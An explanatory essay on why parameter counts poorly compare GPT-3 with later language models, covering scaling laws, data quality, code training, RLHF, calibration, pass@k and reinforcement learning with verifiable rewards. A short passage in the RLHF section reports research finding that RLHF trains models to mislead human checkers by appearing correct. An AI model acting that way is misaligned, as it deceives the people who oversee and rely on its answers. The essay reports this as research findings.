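$D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

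Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

To test the conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

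$$\text{GPT-3:}\quad 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00$$

$$\text{Chinchilla:}\quad 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

GPT-3 has a smaller penalty for size than Chinchilla because it is larger, but its penalty for lack of text is four times as large as its penalty for size. Making GPT-3 bigger could have reduced only the size penalty of 0.061. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have reached a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

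Despite a difference of only 0.06, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The GPT-3 figure comes from the benchmark's creators, and GPT-Fathom reports a lower one, 34.3%. A better balance of size and text doesn't account for all of the 24-point gap, because Chinchilla also used nearly twice GPT-3's compute and was trained on DeepMind's own collection of text.

Gopher is a fairer comparison. It had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained with the same amount of compute on almost the same mixture of text. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, and Chinchilla was clearly better, beating it on 51 of the 57 subjects. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

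Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Engineers normally reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run would have reached with its learning rate fully reduced. This distorted their estimate of how model size and the amount of training text should grow together. They also didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large part of a small network. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at $10^{21}$ FLOP. A 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to their own recommended size, finished with a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

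By the 20-to-1 rule, OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's compute on a model with about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. To train a 175-billion-parameter model properly, it would have needed around 4 trillion tokens and more than 12 times the compute.

### Were the constants right?

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted DeepMind's formula to them. The original constants did not match the data well. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and rounding the exponents in the paper made the match worse. The error margins were also far too narrow, since DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

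The correction strengthened the main finding. Taken literally, the original formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the corrected formula gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, that the parameter counts in DeepMind's table differed from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%. Using the recalculated counts left the ratio at about 20.

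The exact constants are still in dispute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of DeepMind's three methods, and includes a new fit to the 217 runs that used less than $10^{21}$ FLOP. Each set of constants gives different losses for GPT-3 and Chinchilla:

| Source of the constants | Lowest possible loss ($E$) | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
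| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 2.04 | 2.02 |

Every fit of the formula predicts that Chinchilla outperforms GPT-3, but each new fit predicts a smaller gap. The formula is good evidence that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, but much weaker evidence of how much this hurt its performance.

### Small models trained for a long time

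Developers soon trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a company serving a model to millions of people has costs beyond training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Based on the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 30 billion parameters would need an estimated 5 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take about 1.5 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, but running it would take only 43% as much per token. After processing about 4 trillion tokens for users, the smaller model would have saved as much compute as its training had added.

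Researchers call this overtraining, although the term doesn't mean the model is flawed. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is over a thousand times GPT-3's ratio. Training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3, for a model less than a twentieth of the size.

Distillation makes parameter count an even less reliable guide to capability. Engineers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". That output can be text or the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that actually came next. GPT-3 had no stronger model to learn from, whereas a modern student benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Neither the student's parameter count nor its own training compute includes that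 earlier compute.

Distillation does not always produce a model that is capable for its size, and training a small model well from the start can work better. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared some models with versions that other groups had compressed by distillation or by pruning (deleting parameters that seem to matter little). The compressed models were usually less capable for their size than the originals.

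### Models with two sizes

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. The model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active. It is nearly four times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters, but about a fifth of the size by active parameters. Both counts are useful, because compute depends mostly on the active parameters, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total.

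Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, already had about 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, ten times as many as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that adding experts helps less as models grow, so the total is a poor substitute for $N$, the parameter count in their formula. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, as rumoured, it has no single size to compare with GPT-3's.

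Total parameter count does seem to be a better guide than active parameter count to how many facts a model knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked many models obscure factual questions. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread among the experts, since an expert can store a fact even if the router rarely selects it.

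### Better text

Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, and Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters. The original Chinchilla formula predicts almost no difference in loss, with 1.99 for Gopher and 2.00 for GPT-3, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. The formula assumes that both models were trained on DeepMind's text, so it leaves out differences in training text, which are one of the most likely reasons for the gap. GPT-3 did better on TriviaQA, scoring 71.2% to Gopher's 61.3% with 64 solved examples in the prompt.

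The computer scientist Sara Hooker told Harvard Magazine (2024) that with junk in the data, "you spend a lot of extra capacity and extra model size" dealing with it. To test a claim like this, researchers have to keep the network and the number of tokens the same and change only the text, as several groups have done.

The evidence is strongest for filtering. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model rate web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings, and kept only the pages rated highly. They then trained two models of under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from the general collection and one from the educational selection. Using the educational selection raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC's science questions from 46% to 57%.

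*DataComp-LM* (2024) turned the same idea into a contest. Its organisers supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text, fixed the training code and let entrants change only which text was selected. The best filter the organisers tried was a simple classifier that looked for text resembling good answers to questions. With this filter, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

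Removing duplicates from the training data helps too. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on the deduplicated data repeated memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens of their synthetic text, which is text that a language model writes or rewrites for training. It outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic dataset. This suggests that better text can more than make up for having less than half the parameters, although the researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, and they chose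 what to compare against.

Some of these gains may come from training on text that resembles the test, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. A filter that favours pages resembling textbooks or answers to questions will favour text resembling MMLU, and the researchers judge filters by scores on such benchmarks. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu probably does know more science, but the four-point gain on MMLU is not a pure measure of that knowledge.

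Better text can favour larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as data quality improves. A developer with good data and a larger budget should then spend more of it on model size.

### Did code make GPT-3.5 smarter?

Training on code clearly improves programming itself. OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on a large amount of code, had 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of GPT-3's. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that Codex solved 21.2% at the first attempt.

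It is harder to tell whether training on code also improves abilities unrelated to programming. People who think so usually point to code-davinci-002, which scored 69.1% on MMLU, 60.2% on GSM8K and 71.6% on BBH, each more than 30 points above davinci.

But OpenAI had changed more than the code between the two models, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a controlled experiment. The improvement was also uneven. On DROP, which requires arithmetic as well as reading, the score fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. On MGSM it reached only 7.9%, even though the model had become much better at the same kind of problem in English.

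*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled experiments with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved scores by up to 8.2% for reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% for knowledge of the world. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. Scores on programming tasks were up to 12 times higher.

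Training on code therefore seems to help with other tasks, but nowhere near enough to double an MMLU score. The effect may be larger in large models, but nobody has publicly tested this at GPT-3's scale. More likely, most of the jump came from OpenAI's other changes.

### How small can a model be?

The scores below for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 come from Zheng and colleagues. The scores for the other two models come from their developers' reports, Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Microsoft released Phi-4 for download in January 2025.

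| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 67.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base model (2025) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| Phi-4 (2025) | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 83.7 | 38.6 |

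The developers used their own prompts, so small differences in score, such as the one between Phi-4 and GPT-4 on MMLU, are not meaningful. The differences on MATH are too large for prompts to explain. Qwen3-0.6B also beats GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU, even though GPT-3 was scored more leniently.

Longer training can't fully explain Qwen3-0.6B's ability. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for being small stays the same however much text a model is trained on. To match GPT-3's predicted loss, a model would therefore need at least 1.4 billion parameters with the original constants, 6 billion with the corrected ones, and 16 billion with the 2026 ones. Qwen3-0.6B is below all three. Its extra ability must come from things the formula leaves out, such as better training text (some of which Alibaba generated with earlier models), a better network design and more training on exam questions.

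Xiao and colleagues tried to turn such comparisons into a general law. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat{N}(S)$ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score $S$. A density of 2 means the model performs like a reference model twice its size. To find $\hat{N}$, they trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve for loss against size and text. They fitted a second curve for benchmark score against loss, using larger public models because the small ones could do little better than guess. Then they worked backwards from a model's score to its loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

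"Densing Law of LLMs" measured capability density, or capability per parameter, in 29 open base models on five benchmarks (MMLU, BBH, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP). The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend named the densing law. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched Mistral-7B, released the previous September, with about a third of the parameters.

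There are good reasons to doubt the pace. The reference models were tiny, so the method has to extrapolate a long way to assign an effective size to a large model. Developers have come to prepare their models for all five benchmarks, which makes older models look less dense than they were. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other benchmarks would give a different rate. They also make small models themselves. Tsinghua University lists the MiniCPM series among the team's releases, and some of the researchers work at the company ModelBest. It is also hard to believe that after two years of doubling every 3.3 months, a model with about 45 million parameters could match the performance of an earlier model with 7 billion.

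Li, who accepts the law for reasoning, gives an example that suggests a slower pace. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on MMLU. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for the same score halves about every 11 months. That change is still large enough that parameter counts from different years can't be compared directly.

### What size still predicts

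Li's main objection is that facts do not compress the way skills do. A better training method may teach a small model to reason, but the model cannot use reasoning to work out the year an obscure museum opened. It has to store the year, which takes about 9 bits if there are about 500 possible years. Experiments by other researchers suggest that language models can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3 could hold at most about 90 gigabytes and Qwen3-0.6B at most about 0.3 gigabytes.

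To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. The hardest are about little-known places and institutions, or about computer scientists whose work few people have cited. Across 93 open models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion, scores rose with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The trend was about 0.1 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero, whereas the densing law implied 1.3.

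The relationship between a model's size and its score may look tidier than it is. Li threw out questions that a stronger model in a chosen set got wrong and a weaker one got right, reasoning that they were probably ambiguous. Since stronger models tend to be larger, this favours questions that fit that relationship. Even with this filtering, an estimate of a model's size from its score could easily be three times too high or too low.

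Older results also support this. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 72.3% on TriviaQA and GPT-3 scored 71.2%, although Chinchilla was 24 points ahead on MMLU. GPT-3's extra parameters seem to have helped, at least with trivia. Gopher is an exception, because it had more parameters than either model but scored 61.3%. A model can only store facts that appear in its training text, and perhaps needs to see them several times.

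Phi-4 is the clearest recent example of a model that is much stronger in skills than in factual knowledge. It did better than GPT-4o, a later and stronger version of GPT-4, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. But on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult short factual questions, it answered only 3% correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. This was partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline when it was unsure, though it got few right even before that training.

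## What did fine-tuning and human feedback add?

Parameter count can be misleading even when the network's design stays the same. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model had GPT-3's design, but fine-tuning made people prefer its outputs to those of a GPT-3 about 135 times as large. Fine-tuning and human feedback made models much better at doing what people asked and at succeeding on the first attempt, but later evidence suggests they added little that the base model could never do. Researchers still disagree about whether newer kinds of reinforcement learning add more.

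### How InstructGPT learned from rankings

In the imitation step, GPT-3 learned to copy responses that contractors had written. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on this small dataset for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting responses it had not seen, which is normally a sign of memorising, but they continued because people preferred the results with more passes.

Next came the reward model. A contractor saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The reward model $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a single number, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

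$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the one with the higher reward 73% of the time. When the researchers tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the predictions were right 69.6% of the time. That is close to the practical limit, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

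In the last step, the PPO algorithm adjusted the language model, written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model produced by the imitation step. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The last term mixes in some ordinary pretraining on text $z$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the penalty and the pretraining term.

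The researchers added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several benchmarks, including DROP and HellaSwag, an effect they called an "alignment tax". The term reduced the declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP and French-to-English translation remained below GPT-3's.

The imitation step and the reinforcement learning for the 175-billion-parameter version together used less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

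### What the raters preferred, and why

For the main test, OpenAI took prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors compared each model's outputs with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only with the imitation step. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to this baseline more often than they preferred plain GPT-3 to it, which is the basis for the famous result.

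Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt. With it, the odds in InstructGPT's favor fell from 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that the reward model uses, a good prompt closed roughly half the gap between the models without any training.

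Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had, so the model had not just learned to please the 40 people who trained it. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Some of the published examples show what GPT-3 was doing wrong. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make a point, but they report that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time, so it could do the task but often did something else.

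A high win rate shows that people prefer the output, which is a real improvement for anyone using the model, but it is weak evidence about how hard a problem the model can solve. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to those models nearly 80% of the time.

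Raters rewarded accuracy, among other things. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 in the preference test did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size.

Human preferences can also diverge from correctness, and training a model on human approval can apparently make it better at appearing correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which people checked a model's answers and programs from before and after RLHF. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the checkers made more mistakes with the outputs from after RLHF, despite putting in at least as much effort.

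### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI tested the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that the exam performance came mostly from pretraining.

Scores on some exams changed much more than the average did. RLHF raised the score on 13 of the 28 exams and lowered it on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is noise, since the rise of 12 percentage points on the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, amounts to three questions.

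The test also favoured the base model because each prompt contained solved questions with explanations, which showed it what a good answer looked like without fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't compare the two models fairly on essays, where the ability to follow instructions probably helps. The test therefore shows only that RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's score when the prompt included worked examples.

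TruthfulQA is the clearest exception. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved the score a lot, so some of the 58-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 probably came from tuning. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

### Why the tuned model knew less about its own errors

RLHF did make one thing clearly worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute

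$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. On part of MMLU, OpenAI reported an error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy had grown from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the base model's good calibration to pretraining. If a model is systematically overconfident, lowering its high probabilities would reduce its loss, so training tends to correct the overconfidence. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer but not a well-calibrated probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model tuned for high scores does better by guessing.

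It is less clear which stage of tuning harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and found that RLHF did little further harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that preference training is responsible instead. Among three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, it found that the one trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the base and imitation-only versions were better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further imitation training restored the calibration of a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures can't settle the question for GPT-4 because they cover only the start and end of tuning.

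Worse calibration doesn't necessarily lower an exam score, because the score depends only on which option the model ranks first. But it does matter to someone using the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

### A weak base model and a strong one

GPT-Fathom shows how tuning changed the scores of two base models. Text-davinci-001 is the fine-tuned version of davinci, and text-davinci-002 is the fine-tuned version of code-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The scores in the table are percentages.

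| Benchmark | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.5 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| MMLU | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| ARC (hard questions) | 35.9 | 53.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| BBH | 39.1 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| DROP | 16.5 | 33.1 | 10.7 | 47.5 | 56.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
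| MGSM | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 22.9 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |

Tuning davinci raised 20 of the 23 scores that count correct answers, by a median of about 7 points. Tuning code-davinci-002 in the same way lowered 17 of the 23, by a median of about 3 points. Reinforcement learning then recovered much of the loss, and the resulting model, text-davinci-003, scored below its base model on 13 benchmarks and above it on 10. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tuning helps weak models most and can slightly lower the scores of strong ones.

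Answer format can explain most of these results. Davinci often failed to answer in the required form until it was tuned. It gained most on multiple-choice tests such as ARC. A stronger base model can pick up the format from one solved example, as Zheng and colleagues observed, so it has less to gain. DROP is an exception, since tuning raised code-davinci-002's score from 10.7% to 47.5%. That model handled reading and arithmetic well on other tests, so it had presumably been losing marks on DROP for the form of its answers.

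The table also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 tuning alone could close. On MMLU, text-davinci-001 scored 12 points higher than davinci, while GPT-4 scored 49 points higher. On GSM8K, the gains over davinci were 3.5 and 80 points. These are low estimates of what tuning could have done for GPT-3, because OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning on text-davinci-001 and later improved its tuning methods. The choice of method mattered a lot, since the earlier davinci-instruct-beta scored 11.1% on WebQuestions, compared with 37.3% for the untuned model.

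### One attempt or a hundred

Tuning also helped a great deal on HumanEval, where its effect is easier to break down into parts. Zheng and colleagues ran each model on every problem many times and recorded pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solved.

| Attempts per problem | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 66.3 |
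| 10 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 82.9 |

The score with one attempt per problem more than doubled from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, while the score with a hundred attempts fell by about three of the benchmark's 164 problems. The base model, code-davinci-002, could already write a correct program for nearly every problem, but on many of them few of its attempts were correct.

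If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$, the chance of success on each try, is 3%, a user who tries once will almost always see a failure, but at least one of a hundred tries will succeed 95% of the time. Tuning can raise $p$ to 60% and barely change the success rate over a hundred tries. Zheng and colleagues describe this as distilling the ability to succeed in a hundred attempts into the ability to succeed in one.

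In the last row, GPT-4 scores below code-davinci-002, which looks implausible because hardly anyone would call GPT-4 the worse programmer. The likely reason is that tuned models repeat themselves, and a hundred nearly identical programs are much less useful than a hundred different ones. Pass@100 therefore partly measures variety, and it probably understates what GPT-4 could do.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

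The same comparison is now central to a larger dispute. RLHF depends on human preferences, but developers of newer reasoning models also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and gives the model a reward of 1 or 0. These models score far higher than their base models, and many people assumed they had learned new ways to reason.

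*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with pass@k. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR versions of the same models on mathematics, and ran similar tests on code and problems with images. The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts steadily fell.

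A model that tries hundreds of times may hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The researchers also tested a model distilled from a stronger one, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts, which shows that the method can detect new ability.

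Yue and colleagues go further and say the base model already contains all the reasoning an RLVR model uses. Their direct evidence for this is weaker, because they checked only two problems to see how likely the base model was to produce the RLVR model's solutions. They also limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and leave open whether much longer training would change it.

The sceptical case has a plausible mechanism. A model gets no reward for a problem it never solves, so standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on the problems where new ability is most needed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard RLVR but argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome the limit.

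Another reply is that new abilities can grow out of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, and that chains of those steps then solve problems the base model could not. Arithmetic shows why this could work. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to find in any realistic number of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem about once in three attempts, even though only its reliability at each step has changed.

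The most detailed evidence for new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers invented a small language in which letters stand for strings of other letters, and trained a model from scratch on single replacements. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to shrink a long string back to one letter, rewarding it only for the right final letter. On the harder problems, a solution that made one replacement at a time would exceed the length limit.

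The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several replacements into one. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it would turn "bae" directly into "a". Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could confirm that these shortcuts were valid and had not appeared in the pretraining steps.

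Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, but then stalled because it copied invalid shortcuts that appeared in successful solutions. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, which reduced such mistakes. The main result held when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, learned to simplify logic circuits.

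The first model already knew every rule and lacked only the room to write the steps out, as a sceptic could point out, but much of what people call skill consists of such shortcuts. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce something the base model practically never does, but not how often this happens in larger models on ordinary tasks, where nobody can list the rules or be sure what was in the training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the new strategies depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, so even here the base model matters a great deal.

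### Does reliability count as capability?

Reliability matters to someone using the model. A programmer who asks once gets a working function 58% of the time from text-davinci-003 and 24% of the time from code-davinci-002. Making a hundred attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out a good one. HumanEval includes tests that do this, but legal questions and essays don't come with such tests. Reliability matters even more in long tasks, where one bad step can ruin the rest.

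The argument against counting gains in reliability is that they can take little compute to add. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and a good prompt produced part of the same improvement with no extra training. If a model needs only a little more training or a better prompt to do a task, a score of zero on that task understates what pretraining achieved and exaggerates the next model's advance.

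It is reasonable to score a model on one attempt per problem or on a hundred, but the two methods can rank models in opposite orders. On HumanEval, GPT-4 beats code-davinci-002 by 42 points with one attempt and trails it by 9 with a hundred. GPT-Fathom gives only the one-attempt score for davinci, 0.0%, so it doesn't show how much programming ability GPT-3 had that a single attempt would miss.

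## How much do prompts, tools and thinking time change the gap?

Other testing choices can change a score even more than the number of attempts. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses an ending for a short passage, GPT-4 leads GPT-3 by about 70 points when both models have to write the letter of their answer, but by about 14 when GPT-3's score comes from the probabilities it gives to each ending.

### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice question

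With the probability method, the tester never asks the model to choose. Software attaches each possible ending to the passage in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to its tokens. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, the ending with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Longer endings have more tokens and so tend to be less probable, which is why testers usually correct for length:

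$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_i \frac{\log P(a_i \mid x)}{n_i}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $a_i$ is one of the endings and $n_i$ is its number of tokens.

With the written method, the prompt labels each ending with a letter. Zheng and colleagues used a program that searched the model's reply for a letter in brackets and, if it found none, took the first character as the answer. A model could therefore assign the right ending a much higher probability than the others and still get no credit.

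The written method differs from the other in two ways, because it adds lettered options and also has the model write its answer. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the letters alone. It gave 22 open models the same questions without examples and compared the probabilities of either the letters or the full text of the options. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full text. Most of the points GPT-3 lost were therefore probably due to the lettered format rather than rambling.

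On MMLU the result was reversed, with 63.6% for letters and 40.1% for full text. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a HellaSwag ending continues a piece of text, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do. But many exam questions make sense only if the reader can see all the options together, especially if one is "none of the above".

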